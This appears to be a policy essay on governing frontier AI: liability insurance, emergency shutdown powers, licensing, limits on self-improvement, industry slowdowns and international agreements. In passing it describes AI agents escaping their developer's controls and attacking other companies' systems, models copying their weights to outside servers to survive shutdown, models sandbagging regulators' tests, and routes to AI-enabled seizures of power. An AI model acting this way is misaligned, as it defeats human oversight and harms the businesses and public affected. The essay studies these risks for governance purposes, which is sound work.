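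For the largest risks, the institute recommends expanding punitive damages, which courts add to ordinary compensation to punish or deter. After a smaller accident, a court would charge the company for the catastrophe that the same conduct could have caused. In the example, the company could not pay $900 million of the expected damage each year. If smaller accidents from the same cause had a 10% chance of happening each year, a court would need to add $9 billion to each award to make up the difference ($900 million ÷ 0.1). American courts would be reluctant to do this, because the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. After an accident that did $10 million of damage, a court could add about $90 million, a hundredth of the $9 billion needed.

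The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 took a different approach to nuclear power. It required American reactor operators to carry private insurance, initially $60 million for a large reactor, and committed the government to provide up to another $500 million. The law capped the industry's liability at the sum of the two. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool that every operator must pay into if any of them has a serious accident. Insurance and the pool together now provide more than $15 billion.

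Under a similar scheme for AI, the developer's insurer could pay first, then a pool funded by all frontier developers, and then the state. The pool would give each company a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety, and perhaps to support common standards. But there are far fewer frontier AI companies than American nuclear reactors, so each contribution would have to be very large.

The state's guarantee would ensure that victims received something, but a free guarantee would also subsidize risk. In the example, if the company paid the first $100 billion and the state the other $900 billion, the guarantee would be worth $900 million a year. If the state charged that amount and halved the fee for a company that halved its risk, the safeguard would save the company $450 million in fees and $50 million in expected liability, more than the $300 million it would cost.

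However, officials would need to estimate the risk to set the fee, and in this example an estimate ten times too low would make the fee far too small to pay for the safeguard. They could not rely on the developer's own estimate, because the developer would save money by giving a lower one. A government that guaranteed the top layer would therefore need its own access to the models, and would have a financial reason to inspect them before an accident.

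## When a government should be able to approve, stop or take over

Compensation cannot bring back people killed in a disaster or stop a pathogen from spreading, so when a developer's mistake could do that kind of harm, someone has to decide beforehand whether the risk is worth taking. Many people, including leaders of the companies that build frontier models, think a government should have the final say. They disagree about how dangerous a model must be before officials can overrule its developer, and about how to keep officials from misusing that power.

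### Why a company lacks the right to decide alone

Most of the people a dangerous model could kill have no dealings with its developer. Unlike the company's customers, employees and investors, they never agreed to be involved, and they can't refuse the risk, appeal against the company's decision or replace its chief executive. They can go to court or press for a new law after a reversible harm, but any control they have over an irreversible one must come before the company makes its decision.

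*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies two tests from political theory, legitimacy and non-domination, to AI governance. Legitimacy requires decision-makers to give reasons that the people bound by a decision could reasonably accept. Non-domination requires that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives, so the people affected need a practical way to challenge and override decisions. A developer could go some way towards passing the first test by publishing a good safety case. It would still fail the second, however careful its executives were, because the people at risk could not overrule them.

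The neighbours of a chemical plant, like the people frontier AI could put at risk, did not each agree to the danger. Most people still accept such plants because elected representatives set the safety rules and officials can close a plant that breaks them. This supports public rules and a public power to enforce them, but it does not show that officials should approve every AI model. Rules and courts may be enough where the possible harm is limited and reversible.

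National governments also only partly pass these tests. An American official answers to American voters, but a pandemic would also kill people in India and Brazil. And a legitimate decision can still be a bad one. If a government blocks a model that would have sped up the search for a medicine, patients who need that medicine will wait longer for it without having agreed to the delay.

*The Checklist* (2024), an essay by Anthropic safety researcher Sam Bowman, sets out what a developer has to get right as AI advances. Bowman expected governments to be heavily involved by the time models are broadly superhuman. If a company is still making the major decisions at that point, he thought its main aim should be to hand them to institutions with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them well, possibly including ones that do not exist yet. His argument implies that a developer has a duty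 to help build those institutions before its models become that capable.

OpenAI takes a similar position in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which says decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". Its detailed proposals are more modest, because they let each company decide whether to release its own models.

### From advice to ownership

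The weakest proposals let outsiders examine a model but not stop it. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that ignores a bad review breaks its promise but not the law. OpenAI's blueprint would make tests compulsory for the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, would run the tests and recommend safeguards, but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

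OpenAI's position moved a little further in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), who runs the company's public policy work, called on its behalf for compulsory national rules based on capability and for shared standards on when development should slow down or stop. Lehane did not propose a body with the power to order a stop.

Other proposals would create that power for emergencies. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft under which the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue the order directly, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Three representatives outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It would include "targeted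 emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Senator Mark Warner's separate proposal of the same name would have a federal standards agency lead the testing of models.

California's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown. It would also let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The European Commission already has some power of this kind, because the AI Act allows it to make a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

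Under licensing, a developer needs permission before developing or deploying a frontier model. Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed such licences in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), alongside safety standards and a duty to register and report. The strongest option is a government-run project, in which the state owns the leading models or directs the people who build them.

The table compares these proposals. Where a proposal does not specify an appeal process, we assume in the last column that ordinary American courts could review the decision.

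| Proposal | Who decides | Evidence | Stage | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | Each company | Independent reviews | Up to the company | None needed, as nobody can order a halt |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer, after a federal test | The model's abilities and how well its safeguards work | Before public release | None needed, as the testers can't block a release |
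| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe | Release or use | A judge hears the case first; higher courts afterwards |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | Development, internal use or deployment | Courts, after the order |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | The federal government | A serious and immediate danger | When the danger arises | "Due process" promised |
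| California's shutdown power (recommendation) | State officials | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | When the danger arises | Courts, after the order |
| California's cap (recommendation) | State officials | Data on automated research | Development and internal use | Courts, after the order |
| Licensing | A regulator | Tests showing that the model is safe enough | Before release, possibly before training | Courts, after a refusal |
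| Government-run project | The government | Its own tests | Every stage | Mainly elections and the legislature |

### What could become law after the elections

None of the federal proposals had become law by 1 December 2026. The FRONTIER Act had the longest history, beginning as part of a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. They split the draft into separate bills and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

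*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. It also describes a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to her changes. Her version would add audits and disclosure requirements for recursive self-improvement. Bills that the old Congress has not passed lapse when the new one meets in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

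The new majorities are too small to override a presidential veto. Donald Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Rob Wiblin, a podcaster who favours much stronger AI rules, thinks a bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes that most legislation needs, but that Congress would struggle to override a veto of a strong one. He is more hopeful about narrower measures, possibly including an emergency shutdown power, and about attaching provisions to spending bills that are hard for a president to veto.

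The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would ban the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to oversee it. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the three state laws, so the pause would affect many more models. Both versions of the bill are in committee.

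California may act sooner, because a president cannot veto a state law. CalMatters reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators to put "real shutdown authority into law". Opinion in the state has changed quickly. In a 2025 report, experts advising the state avoided recommending a kill switch, which had been one of the most divisive parts of an earlier Californian bill, according to Slashdot's *California AI Policy Report Warns of Irreversible Harms*.

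### A model escapes and its developer will not act

Suppose a developer's agents get past its controls and start breaking into other businesses' computer systems, doing $40 million of damage in two days. The chief executive believes the worst is over and refuses to shut the agents down, because that would also interrupt a service that millions of customers use.

Anthropic's draft covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that evade their developer's control. The agents clearly qualify. But the government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent catastrophe, defined by the same thresholds as in the state laws, which are over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The damage so far is 4% of that sum, so the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that harm above one of these thresholds was about to happen.

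Much of the evidence would come from independent evaluators registered with the department. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), they would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk. If the assessment took two days, the report three, and the department and the judge one day each, the agents would have another week to operate. The process could be much quicker, since an evaluator could telephone the department immediately and American judges can issue temporary orders within hours. The threshold is probably a bigger obstacle than the procedure. Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents the leading companies had recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A judge might well have refused to stop the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

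Under California's recommendations, the developer would have to show in advance that it could shut its models down in an emergency, and report a critical incident within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. If it refused to act, state officials could order an immediate shutdown. The governor's announcement sets no minimum amount of damage and no procedure for appeals, so the legislature would have to decide both. Without them, officials could act quickly but could also easily misuse the power.

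Under either plan, a shutdown order may not stop every copy of a model. If the agents run on the developer's own computers, staff can shut the agents down, and a system like OpenAI's Control Room could do it within seconds. But if a model has copied its weights to rented servers, switching off the developer's computers leaves those copies running. Officials would then need legal power over the companies that own the servers, and help from other governments if the servers are abroad.

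### How certain officials should be

Officials can make a mistake by ordering a shutdown or by waiting. Suppose shutting down the service for a week would cost the company and its customers $500 million, and a catastrophe would cost $50 billion. If the shutdown would certainly prevent the catastrophe, it is worth its cost when the chance of catastrophe is above 1% ($500 million ÷ $50 billion). Requiring that a catastrophe be "imminent" could easily make officials wait until the chance was much higher.

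A long halt needs stronger evidence. At the same weekly rate, closing the service for 26 weeks would cost $13 billion, so the chance of catastrophe would have to be above 26% to justify it. These figures are invented, and nobody could estimate the real ones precisely in an emergency. But they support a rule that combines the two plans. An official could order a shutdown for a few days on modest evidence, and the order would then expire unless a judge found good reason to extend it. The model could be stopped before a hearing, but the company would get one soon afterward.

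Officials could also use milder measures earlier. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes private verification of AI systems, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but wanted it to give the government ways to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. For example, a regulator could make a developer stop giving agents internet access until it monitored all of them. In May 2026, when OpenAI's agents had reached the internet but had not yet attacked anyone, this would have cost the company less than a shutdown.

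Anthropic's view of the right threshold seems to have changed. In an essay on 30 November, Dario Amodei outlined legislation that would let officials block models that independent tests had found unsafe. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who agreed with much of the essay but doubted that Anthropic would support such a law. In October Bullock had called the company's draft bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. By November he was arguing that people should judge Anthropic by its lobbying, and that the weak October draft was the only federal bill it had backed. Anthropic could answer him by publicly supporting a bill that contains what Amodei described.

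### When officials misuse the power

The US government has already restricted frontier models without any of these bills. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*, which summarises a study by Congress's researchers. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the restrictions came under export controls, which govern what Americans may send or disclose to foreigners.

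The order came during a separate, bitter dispute over military use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and said the technology was too unreliable for them. Trump told federal agencies to stop dealing with the company, and the defence secretary declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging unlawful retaliation. A federal judge in California suspended the government's measures while the case continued, but an appeals court in Washington declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions.

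The administration defended the designation as a lawful national security measure. Raul (2026), who had signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, argued in *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* that officials were punishing the company for its opinions. The June order was a separate action and may have had a sound security reason. But a government that was fighting Anthropic in court was also able to take the company's best products off the market for 18 days, and outsiders had little way to judge its reasons.

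This history helps explain Anthropic's draft, which would stop every federal department except Commerce from suspending a model and would require a judge's agreement. A president who disliked a company's politics would then need evidence of danger as well as a willing official. But under the same clause, if the Department of Homeland Security found AI agents inside the power grid and the Commerce Secretary was slow to act or sympathetic to the company, nobody else in the federal government could halt the model. Representative Ted Lieu's proposed AI Kill Switch Act would instead give Homeland Security the power to shut a model down.

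Officials can misuse a power by refusing to use it, so a law has to guard against favouritism as well as revenge. It could require the government to publish its reasons for each order, with secret details removed. It could also let a second official, such as a state attorney general, take the evaluators' findings to the judge if the Commerce Department does nothing. Appealing afterwards is weaker protection, because an 18-day order would often expire before a court decided the case.

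### Requiring approval before release

Governments use emergency powers when danger is already close. Licensing is meant to prevent the danger from arising by requiring developers to satisfy a regulator before they go ahead. It also shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must show that a model is safe enough, whereas officials using a shutdown power must show that the model is dangerous.

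The broadest current proposal is Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework that is not yet a bill. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority. High-risk systems would need approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) says the framework does not define an AI company. The framework would also keep AI companies out of search and social media, and give unions and the public seats on their boards. Those provisions address the economic power of large companies but would do little to show whether a particular model is safe. A company's value is also a poor guide to danger, since a less valuable company could own a dangerous model.

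A proposed ballot initiative in California would tie oversight more closely to changes in capability. A commission would certify frontier companies every year and review their plans to expand what their systems can do. In limited circumstances, it could delay an expansion, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*. The commission could therefore act before a model gained new abilities, which is when a check on dangerous cyber ability would be needed.

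The best-known objection is that governments lack the necessary expertise. Licensing works fairly well for medical software. By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI. Rost's ratings, which are one researcher's judgement, describe the agency's system as strong on accountability because officials can examine the evidence, demand explanations and withdraw a product. But most of those devices do one narrow job, such as reading a scan, and reviewers can still assess them. Rost argues more broadly that oversight depends on the overseer's ability to evaluate the system, and that evaluation becomes harder as systems become more capable.

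In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) expects agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models. Money is part of the problem. The draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, an average of $100 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $100 million in about 18 hours.

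Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted in Common Dreams, think more staff would not solve the problem. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what a model might do in future, so official approval could give dangerous work "a stamp of approval". Their argument is strong against a regulator that treats passing a test as proof of safety, but weaker against one that can refuse a licence because the evidence is inconclusive. Such a regulator would refuse often, though, and might in effect impose the ban that their reasoning points towards.

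OpenAI would build CAISI's expertise first and add duties gradually, which is sensible. But its blueprint also lets a developer release a model without penalty if CAISI misses its review deadline. Suppose CAISI can review ten models a year and developers submit thirty. Developers could release twenty of them without a review. Under a strict licence, every model would have to wait for its review, and the last would take three years. A better rule would let the developer go ahead after a missed deadline if earlier tests put the model well below a dangerous threshold. If those tests suggested that it was close, the developer would have to wait.

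Ordering an emergency stop takes less expertise than granting a licence. An official needs only ordinary evidence to establish that AI agents have broken into a hospital's computer systems, but approving a model requires predicting how it will behave. A government with a weak technical staff could therefore use a shutdown power responsibly before it could run a good licensing system.

### Capping self-improvement

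A cap on recursive self-improvement is the hardest of California's proposals to put into law because the term has no agreed definition. The governor's announcement describes a model that designs its own successor without human input. Lehane wrote in September that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening. A cap based on the governor's definition might therefore apply to nobody, even though Anthropic has since said it met its own threshold for automated research.

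A broad definition would cover too much. Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, asks whether it would include a programming agent that improves a training system, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. Almost every frontier developer now uses AI in these ways. The Sanders and Casar bill has a similar problem. Its criteria for superintelligence include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. If meeting any one of these were enough, existing models might qualify.

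Regulators could instead cap the computing power that developers use to automate AI development, which can be measured. California's report recommends that developers disclose this amount. Suppose the state let AI systems design and run experiments on no more than 10% of a developer's research computers. With the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example of a normal year, the same 10% could support nine times as much automated research a year later, so the regulator would have to keep lowering the cap. A developer could also evade the cap by having an employee click "approve" before every experiment, so an inspector would have to check whether people were really choosing the experiments.

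A waiting period is easier to check. Amodei has suggested that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build more advanced ones. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI called this too fast, and a simple example supports him. If automated research had cut the time between generations of models from twenty weeks to four, a wait of 60 to 90 days would add roughly nine to thirteen weeks, for a total of thirteen to seventeen. Progress would still be faster than before automation, although the wait would give people much longer to examine each model.

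Some proposals would require several months of public use before a developer could use a model for its own research. Lorica doubts this would reveal much, since the public can't give a model access to a developer's training systems. Independent tests in a copy of those systems would be more informative, and a developer that finished them early would have less reason to complain about the delay.

### Washington or the states

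If California ordered a shutdown, people in Texas and Japan would lose a service because of officials they did not elect. Legitimacy is therefore a reason to prefer national to state control of a model that people use everywhere. A federal regulator also has access to classified intelligence and weapons experts that a state cannot easily match. OpenAI gives these reasons, among others, for wanting a federal law to replace state laws on the same risks.

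Congress has not passed such a law, and removing state rules first would leave the public depending on company promises. The first version of the FRONTIER Act came from a draft that would have imposed a three-year block on state laws about how developers build models. Trahan's rewrite would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, and the SAFE AI Act would also set a minimum that states could exceed. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law. Its October draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and critics can fairly doubt that a law with such a high threshold for action is strong.

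Letting states set stricter testing rules does limited harm, because a developer can usually meet the strictest rule everywhere, but a single shutdown order can affect the whole world. If each authority with shutdown power has an independent 2% chance of using it wrongly in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown that year is about 4% with two authorities and about 64% with all fifty states (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

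A reasonable compromise would give the power to both the federal government and the state where the developer has its headquarters, with short time limits and a quick hearing before a judge in either case. The state could act if the federal government was unwilling, as many Californians think it is now. Most American frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so its legislature would have unusual influence over people elsewhere. This defect is easier to accept for a power to pause a model for a few days than for a power to decide permanently what the world may use.

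### A government that runs the project itself

Public ownership would remove one conflict of interest, since a government project would not need to sell a model to pay for its chips. A single national project could also end the race between domestic companies. In the earlier example of five developers, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the total risk was about 4.9%. One project with the same 1% risk would lower the total to 1%, if no foreign competitor took the others' place.

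But the same project would concentrate an extraordinary amount of power. A political leader with highly capable models could need fewer cooperative soldiers and officials, just as a chief executive with such models would need fewer accomplices. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. The systems could be openly loyal to one leader, their builders could have given them secret loyalties, or the group could have exclusive access to abilities that nobody else could match.

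A national project makes exclusive access more likely. It would also put the models under the government that already controls the army and the police. In the example, merging the five companies would stop being worthwhile if it raised the yearly chance of an illegitimate seizure of power by more than about 3.9 percentage points, assuming the two disasters were equally bad. Nobody can estimate that increase well, and it would depend greatly on whether the country had strong courts. The dispute over Claude is a warning even for the United States, because the uses that Anthropic refused included mass surveillance, and a government that owned the model would not have needed the company's consent.

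Keeping development in private companies does not remove this danger. An executive who controlled the only highly capable model could use the same methods and would not face elections. The advantage of having several companies under a public regulator is that one group builds the models, another can stop them and a third commands the army. A government-run project would have to recreate that separation inside the state. At a minimum, the legislature would need its own evaluators with full access, and no single official should be able to change which instructions the models will obey.

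A temporary takeover would concentrate power less than a permanent one. Bank regulators can take control of a failing bank, keep its essential services running and then sell it or close it. A similar power would be appropriate when an AI developer refuses an order to stop its agents. Officials could secure the weights, replace the managers who defied the order and keep safe services available to customers. The law should set a fixed date for returning the company and forbid the government from using the models for anything else in the meantime. Otherwise a government that wanted a company's models for surveillance could use an emergency as an excuse to take them.

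## Coordinated slowdowns and international agreements

A national government can stop a developer in its own territory, but it has no authority over developers abroad. A pathogen designed with a Chinese model could kill people in France, and an American company's agents can break into computers in Australia, as one of OpenAI's did. Stolen or published model weights can also end up in the countries with the weakest rules.

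One country can still do a lot about most of these dangers, for example by repairing software flaws or stockpiling vaccines. Automated AI research is harder to handle alone because much of the danger comes from the speed of progress, and a developer that slows down by itself falls behind faster than it would have before automation. If automation has doubled its rivals' pace, a six-week pause puts it twelve weeks of ordinary progress behind. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* points out that every company is therefore afraid to slow down first. Governments have a similar fear about each other, so most proposals at this level call for coordination.

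### What the letter and the essays asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives had signed it. By 2 August, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

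The letter asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic had similarly said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development (Tech Newsday, *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development*, 2026).

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, turned the idea into an if-then rule. The government would identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company passed a threshold, it would have incentives to move computing power and staff to safety research or to new uses of existing models. But the institute's researchers were not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues therefore concentrated on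 measures that would be useful anyway, such as technology for checking whether another country is keeping an agreement.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei went further and called for companies to slow the improvement of their models' capabilities. They would continue training but take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. The governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the essay describes four levels of possible coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

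Amodei thought "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on making models behave as intended. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then, unlike today's, could not deceive people or hack computers well enough for researchers to learn much from them. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

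In November he proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### A limit on computing power for research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has worked out in some detail how a government could slow its own developers. In *How to pace the US frontier*, it proposes dividing each company's computing power into three parts. For a company with a million identical chips, the division would be:

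- At least 70%, or 700,000 chips, would run existing models for outside customers. The company could therefore continue to earn money.
- At least 25%, or 250,000 chips, would do safety research. The company would have to publish the results and nearly all the code.
- The remaining 5%, or 50,000 chips, could be used to make models more capable. This covers training, experiments and any AI systems that do the research.

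The publication rule exists because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. If a company used the 25% for capabilities research, it would fund all of the work and its competitors would get the results for free. The AI Futures Project would start this share at about 5% while regulators work out which details companies may keep secret.

Auditors with the same access as trusted employees would check that work recorded as customer service was done for customers. These audits wouldn't stop a company from asking a friendly firm to generate training data with its model and then buying the data back, or from training new models on its customers' conversations, so the proposal would ban both. Companies could still stockpile training data before the limit took effect, or train a model to do badly on the tests that regulators use to adjust the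 shares.

The audits would have to be very accurate. If the company disguised 50,000 chips' worth of research as work for customers, it would misreport only 7% of its customer computing but double its research. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power, so even an honest company's effective limit would be closer to 10%.

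Another weakness of a fixed share is that most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather slow down later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the models can do more of the safety research. Its ideal rule would limit risk directly, such as by allowing each company no more than a 1% chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. Three companies at that limit for 18 months would together have about a 42% chance of causing one (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). The group considers such a high limit because, in its example, unrestricted development has a 75% chance of ending in a takeover. Those probabilities are guesses, and assessors could easily disagree about them by a factor of ten. A limit on computing shares is cruder, but a regulator can enforce it without resolving that disagreement, and would find it harder to single out a company the government disliked.

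The group's members agree that strict limits should apply once companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would be worthwhile now.

### When rivals agree to slow down

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed to delay their next models by six months, their customers would wait longer for better products, and neither company would risk losing those customers to the other. A good motive might not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competition on price would lead to unsafe buildings.

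A company can lawfully slow down by itself, ask the government for new rules, or obey a law that slows everyone. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support, and The New Indian Express reports that he wants an antitrust waiver. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that days after his essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal deal to slow AI development. The heads of all four companies' AI businesses had publicly supported pacing, but the consumers would normally have to prove that the companies actually agreed with each other.

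Antitrust law also protects smaller competitors, and several of them oppose a slowdown. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, told WKAR that his institute's model was about six months behind the best ones. He expects an industry-wide freeze to let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, similarly objects that only large, established companies could afford to comply with the rules Amodei wants. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it.

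Bellamy's objection is strong against a rule that freezes every company where it stands, but much weaker against a limit that starts at a particular level of capability, because companies below that level could keep working and narrow the gap. A narrow waiver could also let rivals agree on safety tests and the pace of frontier research, with officials present, while still forbidding agreements on prices. But a waiver only permits companies to cooperate. If one refused, the others would be back where they are now, so a law that covers all of them would work better.

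### The case against slowing down

Donald Trump is the most powerful opponent of a slowdown. He has called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He has said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If that is right, a country that slows down and loses the AI race also loses overall, however careful it was.

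In 2025, before the pacing debate began, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He argued that companies make AI safer by developing it openly rather than behind closed doors. He has since complained that predictions of doom discourage the investment that would make AI safer and more useful. Outside scrutiny does find faults that a company's own staff miss, but this supports openness more than speed, and the AI Futures Project's limit would require more publication than happens today. Nvidia also has a lot of money at stake, since it sells the chips that developers use to train their models.

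The more Chinese developers rely on American work, the less an American slowdown would help China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are about seven months behind. American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers seem to make up the difference largely by distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy.

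The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. Working at half speed for two years would also lose them a year of progress. Without an agreement, the United States could therefore gain at most about Amodei's extra year or two, and possibly less. These estimates are rough because nobody outside the companies knows how good their unreleased models are. A government might also not notice that it had lost its lead until too late. The estimates support a slowdown of some months by the United States alone, but a longer one would probably need China's cooperation.

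Measures that protect the American lead may make cooperation with China harder. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. In *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, ChinaTalk estimates that China gets about a fifth of its AI computing power by renting it abroad, but doubts that the department will enforce the rule. Amodei wants both export controls and talks with China. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to "curb China's AI development".

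### Four designs for international agreement

The proposals for international control differ greatly in how much they ask of states.

| Design | What states would do | What others could verify | Why a state might comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standards among safety institutes | Test models in similar ways and compare results | Whether the tests give consistent results; almost nothing about secret models | It costs little and improves the state's own tests |
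| Inspection agency on the nuclear model | Declare large data centres and admit inspectors | The number of chips and, with enough access, their use | It gets chips or advanced models in return |
| Treaty halting development | Ban large training runs and dangerous research | Large training runs; research only partly | It fears a catastrophe and believes its rivals have stopped too |
| Deterrence | Threaten to sabotage a rival that is about to dominate AI | Whatever its spies can find | It fears an attack |

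Nine countries and the European Union founded a network of AI safety institutes in 2024. China was not a founding member, and the network cannot order anyone to stop developing AI. It can still help with stricter agreements by making members' tests consistent, because two governments cannot enforce a shared threshold if their tests produce different results.

The International Atomic Energy Agency is the nuclear model for an international AI agency. It checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them, and in return the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises those countries help with peaceful nuclear technology. OpenAI's leaders proposed a similar agency for superintelligence in 2023. Such an agency could offer countries access to chips in return for inspections. But a spy can copy a model's weights, while plutonium can't be copied. The nuclear treaty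 also lets five recognised powers keep their weapons, whereas an AI agency would achieve little unless it could inspect the United States and China.

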